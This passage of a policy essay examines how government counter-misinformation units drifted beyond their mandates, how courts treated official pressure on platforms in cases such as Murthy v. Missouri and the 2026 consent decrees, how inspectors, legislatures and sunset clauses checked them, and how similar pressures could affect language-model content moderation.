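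CISA fits the theory reasonably well. The parties in Congress disagreed about domestic falsehoods, the agency worked on them anyway, and the details took years to come out. Twitter fits less well, since its leaders could change a rule quickly and did so after the Hunter Biden laptop story. British ministers could also redirect their unit without a vote, so they probably either did not know what its analysts wrote about critics or did not mind.

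The theory allows for agencies that do not want more work. The GEC, for example, did less than Congress had required. Drift can narrow a policy as well as widen it. Some discretion is useful because a fixed law can become outdated.

### Did the threat itself change?

The strongest rival explanation is that the bodies expanded in response to a real threat. Domestic accounts repeat foreign claims, and many false claims have no foreign source. A team limited to monitoring foreign accounts would have missed nearly everything the Election Integrity Partnership found in 2020.

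Several kinds of evidence could separate a changed threat from the internal causes:

- **Timing.** Reports of the new threat should come before the expansion, and from people outside the team that stands to grow.
- **Accuracy.** If a team is following a real threat, its flags on the new material should be about as accurate as its earlier ones. If it is stretching a category, accuracy should fall.
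- **Retreat.** Scope should shrink when the threat does.

The evidence on the British unit is mixed. The danger from 5G rumours was real, and referrals later concentrated on Russian state-backed material, as one would expect if the unit was following the threat. Twitter's rejection of most referrals looks like overreach, but without a rejection rate for earlier referrals, nobody can tell whether the unit's accuracy fell. The evidence on platforms is also mixed. Meta ended its worldwide Covid-19 rules after the emergency but kept most of the bans on vaccine claims that it had added during it.

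Teams can also misjudge whether a threat has receded, because their own errors can hide the change. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to estimate how common violations are, and notes that when violations are rare, most of the bias comes from false positives. Suppose 100 of 100,000 posts break a rule, and a labeller catches 90% of them but also wrongly labels 1% of permitted posts. It will report about 1,089 violations, including 999 mistakes. If the true number halves to 50, the reported total falls only 4%, to about 1,045, and the team might sincerely conclude that the problem had hardly changed.

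Even a real change in the threat would justify only a request for a wider mandate, not an expansion without one.

### The problem of selecting only scandals

Most of the detailed evidence on these bodies exists because somebody suspected wrongdoing. Members of Congress issued subpoenas, campaigners requested files and publishers went to court. A unit that kept to its mandate would have attracted much less attention.

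Estimates of how common drift is can be badly distorted when investigators are more likely to examine units that drifted. Suppose 10 of 100 units drift, and investigators expose 8 of those 10 but examine only 5 of the other 90. The public then knows of 13 units, 8 of which drifted, so drift looks like the usual outcome even though only 10% of all units drifted.

Studying only the units that caused scandals also makes it hard to identify why mandates expand. All of those units may have had vague definitions, but so may all the units that caused no scandal. To learn whether vague definitions matter, a researcher would have to choose cases before knowing how they turned out, for instance by taking every unit that a group of governments founded between 2015 and 2020 and recording its scope each year.

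Defenders of the units cannot assume that the undocumented cases are innocent, though, because secrecy hides drift as well as good conduct. The British team's emails to TikTok, for example, came out only because of an American subpoena. The documented cases are good evidence that drift happens and of the forms it takes, but they cannot establish how often it happens, and they give only weak support for ranking the five causes.

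### What an automated system could inherit

Elastic definitions carry over most directly to AI moderation, because a language model has to interpret the same vague words as a human moderator. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models that read both images and text on posts from the social network Bluesky. With more detailed policy instructions, the models flagged posts more conservatively and agreed more closely with human annotators. A short, vague rule may therefore be applied more broadly than a detailed one.

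Uneven blame can enter through the choice of model. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares moderators by their expected cost:

$$R = (1-\pi)\,FA + \pi\lambda\,Miss$$

Here π is the share of content that is harmful, *FA* is the rate of false alarms on harmless content, *Miss* is the rate at which the model overlooks harmful content, and λ is again the relative weight of a miss. OLMo-2-7B did best when harmful content was rare, while Gemma-2-9B did best only when harmful content was common and misses were weighted heavily. A company that fears news coverage of missed harms could restrict more speech by choosing a stricter model, without changing its rules.

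The owner of an AI moderation system still has a salary or budget to protect, and extending the system to a new subject costs much less than hiring a new team. Crises and outside partners can also affect automated moderation if an emergency instruction stays in place or a supplier changes the model.

It is less clear whether models show the effect Levari found. A model that judges each post in a fresh conversation cannot detect that violations have become rarer. The risk arises when an operator puts many posts through one conversation to save money. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, asked four older models to score documents for relevance in batches. The models generally scored the same document higher when it followed irrelevant documents than when it followed highly relevant ones, which resembles the human effect. One model, LLaMa2-70B, did the reverse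 in the longest batches.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 newer models on three tasks, including whether forum comments were appropriate. Each model judged an item either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier answers. In about 11% of the content moderation comparisons, the earlier answers changed the model's most common verdict. Across all tasks, the shift was about twice as large for items on which the model was already unsure. Five earlier answers had about as much effect as fifty.

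Temkit concludes that past answers pull the next one in the same direction, which would be the opposite of the human effect. But the direction is uncertain. A follow-up on code review measured two small models' probabilities directly and found that "yes" became more likely after either kind of history, even one of mostly "no" answers. The content moderation result was also the least secure of the three. None of these experiments repeats Levari's design by making clear violations steadily rarer for a language model.

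Examples in a prompt may have a similar influence. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models saw eight examples of shopping decisions, some about pleasure and some about practical use. The more examples were about pleasure, the more readily the models treated the next purchase as being about pleasure too, and context mattered most in ambiguous cases. A moderation prompt full of violations could plausibly make a model more likely to treat a borderline post as a violation.

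Retraining could widen or narrow what a system counts as a violation. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network, much simpler than a language model, on data in which one category became rare. The network then favoured the common category and identified only 61% of the rare cases. An AI moderator retrained on recent posts might therefore miss more violations as they became rarer. But if human reviewers had already widened the category when they labelled those posts, the retrained model would learn their wider standard and apply it to every post.

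## Separating persuasion from coercion in court

American judges have examined much of the same conduct as the auditors and congressional committees, but they apply a different test. Under the First Amendment, it doesn't matter whether an agency kept to its mandate, because an agency can threaten a company while doing the job Congress gave it.

### Why officials may argue but not threaten

The First Amendment limits the government and leaves private companies free to choose what they publish. A platform can take down a lawful post because it is false, rude or dull, and the author has no free-speech claim against the company. Officials can speak too, so a health secretary may say publicly that a post is wrong and tell the platform the same.

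But officials have powers that other critics lack, such as the power to prosecute a company or revoke its licence. If they use those powers to get a post removed, the government does through the company what the Constitution forbids it to do directly. In *jawboning*, Masnick and Gellis trace this line between persuasion and coercion to *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision.

In that case, a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it thanked the distributor in advance for his co-operation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions to the state's attorney general. Police officers then visited to ask what he had done about the lists, and he stopped selling the books. The Court held that this was informal censorship despite the polite wording, because people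 do not lightly ignore a veiled threat from officials.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a financial regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the American gun-rights group, said that New York's insurance regulator had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. As Techdirt's *Unanimous SCOTUS To States* (2024) noted, all nine justices sided with the NRA, though probably not all of them liked its message. They asked whether a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The Court drew on four factors that lower courts had used:

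- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory power over the company
- whether the company took the message as a threat
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing.

Suppose an official emails a platform about the false Elm Street post. Writing "This polling station is open" gives the platform information, while writing "Take this down or we will reopen the inquiry into your merger" threatens it. The case is harder to classify if the official asks on Monday why the post is still up and says on Tuesday that the government is reviewing the law that protects platforms from lawsuits.

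### Missouri v. Biden, from injunction to reversal

Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration in May 2022. Five individuals joined them, including Aaron Kheriaty, a psychiatrist; Jill Hines, a Louisiana campaigner against Covid-19 restrictions; and Jim Hoft, founder of the website The Gateway Pundit. The plaintiffs alleged that officials had pushed platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19, the 2020 election and the Hunter Biden laptop story. Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026) reports that, according to court documents, the demands affected even memes of the actor Leonardo DiCaprio pointing at a television.

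On 4 July 2023, Judge Terry Doughty issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred officials across much of the federal government from urging platforms to remove protected speech, with exceptions for matters such as crime and national security.

That September, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, struck out nine of Doughty's ten prohibitions and removed several agencies from the order, including the State Department. Techdirt's *5th Circuit Cleans Up District Court’s Silly Jawboning Ruling* (2023) welcomed the changes. The court modified the remaining prohibition to bar officials from coercing platforms or "significantly encouraging" them to suppress protected speech. Significant encouragement means involvement so close that the company's decision is really the government's.

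That second standard proved hard to apply. In September the judges found that CISA had probably done nothing unconstitutional. In October they reconsidered, decided that the same switchboarding emails were probably unlawful, and added CISA to the injunction, partly because it had told platforms whether the posts it forwarded were true or false. The Supreme Court suspended the injunction later in October and agreed to hear the case, by then called *Murthy v. Missouri*.

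On 26 June 2024, the Court reversed by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the claim. A plaintiff must show a real injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would remedy. A plaintiff seeking an injunction must also show a substantial risk of future injury, since an injunction can't undo past harm.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that most of the plaintiffs could not connect a particular restriction to a particular official's message. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and had begun restricting some of the plaintiffs before most of the government contacts at issue. Barrett thought Hines, who had the best case, could just "eke out" a link between the White House and some past restrictions, but could not show that they were likely to happen again. The majority also rejected the argument that people could sue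 over the removal of other people's posts merely because they wanted to read them.

The Court did not decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment. In *Plaintiffs Lack Standing to Sue Over Government Jawboning*, Goldman, who is scathing about the lower court, stresses that the ruling was only procedural. The ruling also did not end the lawsuit, and in November 2024 Doughty let the plaintiffs seek more evidence that they had standing.

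Later cases show how much the standing rule can exclude. In *Dressen v. Flaherty*, people who said Covid-19 vaccines had injured them sued over restrictions on their posts. Goldman's *COVID Jawboning Lawsuit Dismissed (For Now)* describes a December 2025 opinion by a Texas magistrate judge, who accepted that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged past pressure but found no basis for an injunction, partly because President Trump had signed an order against federal censorship. The plaintiffs had standing to seek damages from some former officials, but the Texas court lacked jurisdiction over those officials. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represents the plaintiffs, has asked the Fifth Circuit to revive the case, according to its press release.

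Goldman doubts that the allegations tied officials closely enough to particular posts, but he also objects to the judge's confidence in the executive order. Protection from jawboning should not depend on which party is in power. By the time a court decides a case, the officials may have left and the pressure may have stopped, and both count against an injunction.

### The dissent and the disputed findings

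Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, would have let Hines sue and ruled for her. He focused on the White House's dealings with Facebook. In March 2021 a White House adviser complained to Facebook about unanswered questions and wrote that officials were "considering our options on what to do about it". That July, President Biden said platforms were "killing people", and days later his communications director said the administration was reviewing their protection from lawsuits. Facebook then promised to do more. Alito considered the White House's conduct as coercive as the regulator's in *Vullo*, only more subtle.

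Facebook's internal messages support part of that account. In July 2021, after Facebook had withdrawn its February rule, an executive asked why the company had been using it to remove claims that the virus was man-made. A colleague replied that the company had been "under pressure from the administration and others to do more". The House Judiciary Committee later published the exchange. It is good evidence that pressure helped produce a rule that did not fit Facebook's stated purpose, though "and others" leaves unclear how much of the pressure came from the administration. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that the administration had repeatedly pressed the company over Covid-19 content, but that the decisions were Facebook's own.

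The plaintiffs also rely on Doughty's findings. The Fifth Circuit largely endorsed them, agreeing that "unrelenting pressure" from certain officials had probably suppressed millions of posts. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* cites more than 20,000 pages of documents and the dissent's description of the conduct as "blatantly unconstitutional".

Barrett's majority, however, called many of Doughty's findings "clearly erroneous". Doughty had written that Twitter set up a streamlined process for "censorship requests" from the White House. In the document he cited, an official asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter told the official about a portal for similar problems. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* adds that an angry White House email to Instagram, which Doughty treated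 as coercion, was about Biden's account failing to gain followers.

In *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, Renée DiResta (2026) of the Election Integrity Partnership says Doughty attributed to her four times a statement she never made, that the partnership was designed to "get around unclear legal authorities".

These errors badly weaken the claim that officials suppressed millions of posts. They do much less damage to Alito's argument, which rests on the wording and timing of real messages from the White House to one company. The officials' defenders can say that Facebook often refused what officials wanted and had its own reasons to remove vaccine rumours. The Court left open whether the messages amounted to a threat, and no final judgment has settled the question.

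### What the two 2026 decrees require

The Trump administration ended two of the main lawsuits with consent decrees, which are settlements that a court enters as enforceable orders. The parties signed the *Missouri v. Biden* decree on 23 March 2026, and Doughty accepted it two days later. Judge Jeremy Kernodle in Texas signed the other on 8 April, settling a case over the State Department's GEC brought by Texas and two conservative news companies, The Daily Wire and the publisher of The Federalist.

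| Term | March decree | April decree |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and CISA | The State Department, its contractors and its agents |
| Whose speech it protects | Kheriaty, Hines, Hoft, and officials and agencies of Missouri and Louisiana | Americans and domestic media outlets |
| Platforms | Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube | No fixed list |
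| Main prohibition | Threatening platforms, or unilaterally directing or vetoing their decisions | Using, requesting or funding electronic tools meant to suppress protected speech |
| Follow-up | Notice to staff within 30 days | Notice within 30 days, yearly compliance letters, and training in 2030 and 2035 |
| End date | Ten years after signature and court approval | 31 January 2036 |

The March settlement, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree*, is much narrower than its publicity suggested. It protects only the plaintiffs' own posts, and they must give the agencies a list of their accounts. If the CDC threatened to silence a doctor in Ohio who was not a plaintiff, the doctor could not enforce the decree. TikTok is not on its list of platforms. The enforceable prohibition also does not cover the White House, even though White House messages to Facebook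 were the strongest evidence in the case.

The agencies can still tell platforms that a post is false, pass on information that companies "are free to use as they wish", and criticise posts in public, provided they do not attach a threat. The prohibition does not mention significant encouragement, the ground on which the Fifth Circuit had added CISA to its injunction. CISA could therefore resume much of its switchboarding without breaching the decree.

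If an agency makes a threat, the plaintiffs must first give it 15 business days to correct the problem. A judge can then declare the statement void and order the agency to withdraw it, but cannot award damages under the decree or make a platform restore a post.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Trump Administration Agrees to Consent Decree in Missouri v. Biden* (2026) says the decree's terms seem to follow *Vullo* and perhaps go further by mentioning "economic" sanctions. Its author says he advises the group representing Kheriaty and Hines. If he is right about the terms, the decree mostly requires three agencies to follow a rule that already bound them.

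Supporters of the consent decree value it as a precedent for behaviour, if not for law. The Washington Post's editorial board praised it as an example that future litigants could use against the government, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. In *Finally! A Win in Missouri v. Biden*, Kheriaty called concern about the limited set of plaintiffs understandable but denied that they were now the only Americans with protection. He is right that everyone still has the First Amendment, but anyone the decree doesn't cover has to start a new lawsuit and prove standing.

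The State Department's obligations go further. The *Consent Decree* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas bars the department from using electronic tools to "knowingly or intentionally" suppress, demonetise or downgrade Americans' protected speech, or asking others to do so. The department also may not fund or promote fact-checking or media-rating products that it intends anyone to use for that purpose. The definition of fact-checking covers tools that discredit a statement for allegedly lacking context, a common charge against malinformation. It exempts Community Notes and the government's own speech.

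Grants for tools against foreign threats must include an instruction not to use the tools against Americans. Recipients must also make reasonable efforts to avoid doing so by accident, for instance by limiting where a tool operates. The two news companies get extra protection because the department may not feature a tool on its website if the tool has the effect of downgrading their work, even if that is not its purpose.

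The department keeps most of its foreign work. It can use tools internally against foreign threats, including on speech with a direct link to a hostile foreign operation, and it can work with other governments. Officials may criticise Americans' speech or encourage "self-restraint". Each year, after a reasonable inquiry, the department must send the news companies a signed letter confirming that it has complied. The March decree has no check this regular, but the department is reporting on itself. The companies must go through at least 60 business days of investigation, and usually a further exchange, before they can ask the court to act.

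The Federalist (2026) reads the decree as stopping a future administration from creating another centre to secretly prompt platforms. That reading is reasonable for the State Department, but the decree would not cover a new centre in another department. The Federalist also says that evidence in the case confirmed that GEC funded tools that target domestic outlets.

The evidence of government involvement in rating publishers is mixed. *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* (DiResta, 2026) cites a declaration by NewsGuard that no State Department money paid for its ratings of American publishers. The news companies replied that GEC had promoted NewsGuard in a directory of tools called Disinfo Cloud, and that a $100,000 award to the Global Disinformation Index supported that organisation as a whole. Kernodle refused to dismiss the case but never ruled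 on whether the promotion and the award made the government responsible for the ratings.

### Settlements that both sides wanted

The administration agreed with the people suing it, whereas defendants normally settle to avoid the risk of losing. The March decree opens with President Trump's statement that his predecessor "trampled free speech rights". Two of the original plaintiffs, Jayanta Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, had left the case to work for the government they had sued, Bhattacharya as head of the National Institutes of Health. The Justice Department announced the April settlement as "righting the historic wrong".

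Some supporters have treated the agreements as verdicts. In *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), the office of Senator Eric Schmitt, who started the case as Missouri's attorney general, announced that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans. The decree recites the plaintiffs' allegations without concluding that they are true, and the parties agreed that nobody should treat it as an admission or as evidence for those allegations.

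A third case ended in much the same way. Alex Berenson, a writer and critic of Covid-19 vaccines, alleged that Biden officials and Pfizer executives had worked together to get him suspended from Twitter. A New York court dismissed his claims against federal officials in September 2025. The court could not order former officials to stop using powers they no longer had, and it found no right to damages and no substantial risk of future injury. Berenson appealed, and in May 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a settlement without stating its terms. An associate attorney general said the settlement "proves such injustices are over", although the government had won the only ruling on the claims.

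DiResta argues that the administration wanted to lose, so the settlements are weak evidence of what happened under Biden. Her argument is persuasive, though she was a defendant in a related suit and has an interest in the answer. The plaintiffs' best reply is that a new government can end both a wrongful practice and the wrongful defence of it, and that a promise made by a friendly administration still binds an unfriendly successor. The second point is correct, and this power to bind later administrations is the main practical value of both decrees.

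### The suit against the Stanford researchers

Hines and Hoft also sued the private researchers. In May 2023 America First Legal, a group founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, filed *Hines v. Stamos* against Stanford University, Alex Stamos, DiResta and others involved in the Election Integrity Partnership and the Virality Project. When Doughty allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence in December 2024, America First Legal called the decision a critical step towards holding accountable those who had "allegedly colluded with the federal government".

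The evidence did not support them. On 8 September 2020 the Democratic National Committee sent the partnership more than 200 web pages and posts, including one in which Hines urged followers to lobby for an end to the Covid-19 emergency. Facebook restricted her page a day later. But the partnership's analyst had marked her content as out of scope, and nobody found a message from the partnership to Facebook about her. Facebook also did not remove the post.

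Hoft's website or its accounts appeared in 19 tickets from the two projects, and in some of them researchers recommended that platforms remove posts. According to Doughty's account of the replies, which Techdirt quotes, platforms sometimes acted, sometimes found no violation, and at least once had already labelled the post. The plaintiffs found no evidence connecting the researchers to Twitter's suspension of Hoft in February 2021.

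Doughty dismissed the case on 1 July 2026 for lack of standing and jurisdiction. He first barred the plaintiffs from refiling, then issued a second order without that bar. Hines appealed and Hoft did not. On 24 November the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in an unpublished opinion, which does not set a precedent. In response to the argument that undiscovered Slack or Zoom messages might exist, the judges said that a mere possibility "is not evidence" (DiResta, 2026, *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court*).

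This ruling is also about standing, but readers can learn more about the facts from it than from *Murthy*, because the plaintiffs had searched the researchers' records for a link and found none. It does not show what happened to everyone whose posts the partnership reported. DiResta goes too far in saying that the theory of a censorship regime "has lost in every court that has examined the evidence", because Doughty and the Fifth Circuit accepted much of that theory in 2023, before the Supreme Court reversed them.

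Techdirt considers the lawsuit itself an attack on free speech, because private researchers have a right to tell a platform that a post breaks its rules. The case lasted more than three years, and DiResta says Stanford spent millions of dollars on its defence and closed the Stanford Internet Observatory under pressure from lawsuits, subpoenas and politics. Critics who point to the partnership's ties with CISA would still need proof that the government controlled or coerced a decision, which Hines and Hoft did not have.

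Plaintiffs can succeed when officials publicly take credit for a removal, which supplies the link between government pressure and the removal that the plaintiffs in *Murthy* could not prove. Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026) describes an April ruling against Trump administration officials who demanded that platforms remove speech and then boasted about it on Fox News. FIRE's *VICTORY* reports that in November the government agreed to a permanent order protecting a Chicago Facebook group and an app on which people share sightings or videos of immigration agents.

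### When the request reaches an automated moderator

None of these rulings concerned a request to a language model, so we have to infer how they would apply to one. A model has no licence to lose and cannot fear prosecution, so courts would probably ask whether officials threatened the people who run it into building or changing the system.

An official who reports a post through an ordinary channel is probably acting lawfully. In *O'Handley v. Weber* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected a claim against California election officials who had flagged a tweet through a Twitter portal. Such a report gives the platform information, and it should not count as a threat just because a model receives it instead of an employee.

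The system's design could still matter. Suppose a platform programs its moderator to remove any post that a federal agency reports. The agency has made no threat, but its report decides the outcome. If CISA reported a post by Hines, knowing what would follow, she could argue that the agency had "unilaterally" directed the decision and breached the March decree. Other users would have to argue that the arrangement amounted to significant encouragement, or that the agency had coerced the platform into adopting it. The platform would reply that it had freely chosen to trust the agency. That reply would be more convincing if the system could reject reports and sometimes did.

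The State Department's promise about electronic tools would cover a language model that its staff used to find American posts and get them demoted. The decree prohibits knowing or intentional suppression, which does not include accidental errors. But if staff learned that a model meant for foreign accounts regularly caught American ones, and they still used it to get posts demoted, they would find it harder to call the results accidental.

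Officials would have more influence by changing a model's written instructions than by reporting one post. If they persuaded or frightened a company into adding a sentence, the model could apply it to millions of posts without another message from the government. An affected user would struggle to meet the standard in *Murthy*, because no official had mentioned the user's post. Yet the link between the official's request and the decision on the post might be easier to prove than it was with human moderators. If the company had kept the request, the old instructions and the same version of the model, an expert could run the post several times under both sets of instructions and see whether the added sentence changed the result.

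## Checking mandates through inspectors, legislatures, expiry dates and appeals

Courts could examine counter-misinformation work only when someone with a provable injury sued. Inspectors and legislators can act without a lawsuit, expiry dates take effect without one, and users can appeal to a platform without a lawyer. The table compares what each check could reveal, what it changed and how long it took.

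| Check | Evidence available | What changed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of DHS | Interviews and policies | No new limit on scope | 19 months after CISA's team took on all subjects |
| Inspection of FBI contacts with platforms | Interviews and documents | The FBI published its procedures | Seven years after its task force began |
| US congressional committees | Emails and testimony, some under subpoena | A public record, but no new limits in law | More than two years after the 2020 flagging |
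| GEC's expiry date | None needed | GEC closed and its work moved | Eight years, fixed in advance |
| Australia's Senate | The text of a bill | The government withdrew the bill | About ten weeks |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta's rules and its answers to questions | Advice that Meta could decline | 26 months after Facebook's biggest expansion |
| Appeals under the Digital Services Act | One decision at a time | Individual posts return | Usually weeks or months |

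### What inspectors looked for

Large US departments have inspectors general, who audit the department and report to both its head and Congress. They can interview staff and read files without waiting for a complaint, so they could have been the first to question CISA's move from elections to other subjects.

The DHS Office of Inspector General began its audit in January 2021, the same month CISA made the change. The auditors recorded the new scope in their August 2022 report but did not ask whether the law allowed it, because they had set out to examine how well DHS coordinated its work. They interviewed officials from several parts of the department and did not analyse the posts CISA had forwarded.

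The inspectors made one recommendation, that DHS develop a unified strategy. They listed the public's First Amendment rights among the "limitations" on DHS's authority, and suggested that a strategy could reduce the threat of unrest from rumours about vaccines or food shortages. An inspector who judges a department by how much of a threat it covers may encourage it to cover more. DHS accepted the recommendation and expected to finish by August 2023, but it remains open.

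The State Department Office of Inspector General's 2020 audit of the Global Engagement Center (GEC) checked whether the stated purposes of awards fit GEC's mandate, but one case shows how little that check could reveal. Only one award had a stated purpose outside the mandate, encouraging civic activism in Iran, and that was because of a clerical error. The recipient had sent separate proposals to two State Department offices, and GEC staff combined the purpose of one with the objectives of the other. The recipient pointed out the error a month later, but GEC never corrected it.

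Much more seriously, the same award paid for the Iran Disinformation Project, whose Twitter account attacked human rights workers, academics and journalists, including American citizens. A congressional staff member who had read the tweets alerted GEC, which suspended the award on 31 May 2019, eight months after making it, and later ended it. GEC said the activity fell outside the agreed work, so by its own account a programme aimed at Iran's government had been used against its American critics. The auditors mentioned this in a footnote but did not assess the tweets, because they were checking only stated purposes.

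Two years later, the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Global Engagement Center* (2022) examined GEC more broadly and made 18 recommendations, all of which GEC accepted. The inspectors found that GEC had failed to lead other agencies and that contractors made up 70% of its staff. Some employees worried that contractors were deciding to publish reports without approval from a government employee. One official supervised a division of 43 contractors while overseeing six other divisions. A unit run this way could easily drift from its mandate without its leaders knowing, although the inspectors presented the problem as one of management.

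The Justice Department's inspector general came closest to checking the limits on speech. The FBI set up its Foreign Influence Task Force in 2017 to deal with Russia, and widened it after the 2018 elections to cover China, Iran and other foreign adversaries. The inspector general's *Evaluation of the U.S. Department of Justice’s Efforts to Coordinate Information Sharing* (2024) found that the FBI had no specific policy on sharing information with social media companies until February 2024.

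Officials told the inspectors that the FBI started its work with foreign actors and did not monitor posts or investigate particular narratives. The inspectors also read documents and found that the FBI had sometimes told companies which themes a foreign actor planned to promote. This is consistent with the officials' account, because the information still came from intelligence about a foreign actor. But it matters for drift, because a company given a list of themes may find Americans expressing them sincerely.

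The inspectors warned that companies could reasonably take some messages as coercion, and asked the department to explain its safeguards publicly. The new procedures were too sensitive to release in full, so the department promised a summary by the end of July 2024, according to Just Security's *Dept of Justice Promises to Declassify Standard Operating Procedure*. WTOP's *Justice Dept. says it’s committed to sharing info about foreign election threats* (2024) reported that the FBI's procedures became public in August. They allow contact with companies when specific and credible facts tie activity on a platform to a foreign government. FIRE, usually a critic of such contacts, credited the inspectors for acknowledging the risk to free speech.

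An inspection that relies on interviews is much weaker. For *Foreign Disinformation* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked several departments about their work. Officials from State, Homeland Security and Defense said they did not counter Americans who spread disinformation, and CISA officials said they did not distinguish between foreign and domestic threats. Both statements could be true in 2024, when CISA said it was educating the public and had stopped switchboarding. If officials had given the same answers in 2020, they would have concealed the emails to Twitter.

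### What legislators found and what they could change

Congressional committees saw what most inspectors missed because they could demand the messages themselves. Senators could also act quickly when someone gave them documents. In June 2022, six weeks after DHS announced its Disinformation Governance Board, Grassley and Hawley (2022) wrote to Mayorkas about the board's charter and internal memos. These documents required parts of DHS to coordinate funding proposals for counter-disinformation work with the board. This gave the board more influence than its lack of operational powers suggested, though no direct power over anyone's posts. The department's inspectors did not examine the board, which DHS announced after their fieldwork ended.

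The committees were less good at weighing the evidence they found. The majority party chooses the witnesses and writes the report, and it gains more from embarrassing the other party's administration than its own. The Senate Commerce Committee, for example, tried to blame President Biden for emails sent in 2020, before he took office. The committees' reports are most useful where they print the original messages, because readers can check the committee's account against them.

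Exposure also doesn't change the law. Both chambers of Congress had to pass the same bill to narrow CISA's authority or to grant it openly. Individual members had more influence over GEC, because its authority was due to expire.

British committees have weaker powers. They can recommend a review but cannot order one. In 2024 the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee called for an independent review of the Counter Disinformation Unit's activities and strategy, but ministers continued to treat most details of the unit's work as secret. Parliament also gave ministers no consistent message about the unit's proper scope, because other MPs wanted the state to do more. After the 2024 riots, the Commons science and technology committee complained that the Online Safety Act did little about harmful misinformation that was legal.

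Australia's parliament stopped a broad mandate before it became law. In September 2024 the government introduced a bill to let the media regulator approve and enforce industry codes on misinformation and disinformation, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide turnover. The bill covered content that was reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive, and likely to contribute to serious harm, including harm to elections, public health or confidence in the banks. It exempted professional news, satire and reasonable academic or religious discussion.

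The government said platforms had failed to deal with real dangers, and that the regulator would judge companies' systems and could not order them to remove individual posts. Opponents replied that a company facing such fines would remove anything doubtful, and that exempting journalists but not ordinary citizens gave some speakers more protection than others. On 24 November the communications minister withdrew the bill because it could not pass the Senate.

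Legislative scrutiny was the quickest check in the table, and the bill's sponsors had to defend its definitions while these were still easy to change. But a legislature can do this only when a government needs a new law, and the British unit never needed one.

### GEC's expiry date

The 2016 statute that widened GEC's mandate also contained a sunset clause, under which GEC would close eight years after the law took effect unless its mandate was renewed.

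Without a sunset clause, an agency that has drifted is safe as long as either chamber or the president will block a correction. A sunset clause requires both chambers and the president to agree on a renewal, so either chamber can end the agency by doing nothing. This protects strongly against drift, but it can also end an agency that has not drifted and has merely made enemies.

According to the Congressional Research Service, members of Congress proposed a compromise that would have renewed the GEC until 2031 but barred it from funding organisations that would engage in partisan activity or unconstitutional censorship of Americans. The Secretary of State would have had to certify to Congress that grants met this condition before paying them out.

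The proposal addressed the main complaint about GEC, which concerned what its grant recipients did with other money, but its wording might have failed in practice. A private company does not violate the Constitution by rating American news sites, so a secretary could have certified nearly every recipient. A hostile secretary could have refused nearly all of them by calling ratings partisan. A rule that named the conduct, such as rating American outlets for advertisers, would have left the secretary less discretion.

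Congress left these conditions out of the final defence bill. On 17 December 2024, Representative Tom Cole introduced a spending measure that would have extended GEC for a year, but the House did not act on it. Four days later, Congress passed a measure without the extension, and GEC's authority ended on 23 December.

After GEC closed, the State Department moved staff and activities to other offices, and a successor called Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference took over. The work therefore continued for a few months without the statute that had defined its purpose. This can happen when a sunset clause names an office but not its functions. In one respect it left critics worse off, because they could no longer hold officials to GEC's founding law.

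Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed GEC's successor on 16 April 2025. He accused the office of acting to "silence and censor the voices of Americans", according to *The Downfall of the Global Engagement Center and Disappearing Guardrails Against Disinformation* (Scherling, 2025). James Rubin, GEC's last head, had said in 2023 that GEC did not examine "the US information space". The Iran project was an exception, but GEC shut it down before Rubin arrived.

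### What abolition cost

The closures extended beyond the State Department. The Next Move's *America's Information War Self-Own* reports that by April 2025 the FBI had disbanded its Foreign Influence Task Force, only months after publishing the procedures its inspectors had requested. DHS had put CISA's foreign-influence staff on leave. On 18 April the National Science Foundation ended support for research on combating misinformation, disinformation and malinformation, on the grounds that it might infringe protected speech.

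The State Department also ended agreements with European countries on countering disinformation from hostile states. Rubin called this a "unilateral act of disarmament", according to Newswav's *US ‘terminates agreements with Europe’ to help fight disinformation from hostile states*.

Supporters of abolition can answer that much of the work was duplicated. State Department inspectors had found in 2022 that Homeland Security, Defense and the intelligence agencies ran similar programmes, some with much more money than GEC. That was a good argument for closing GEC, but it became weaker as the government cut the other programmes too.

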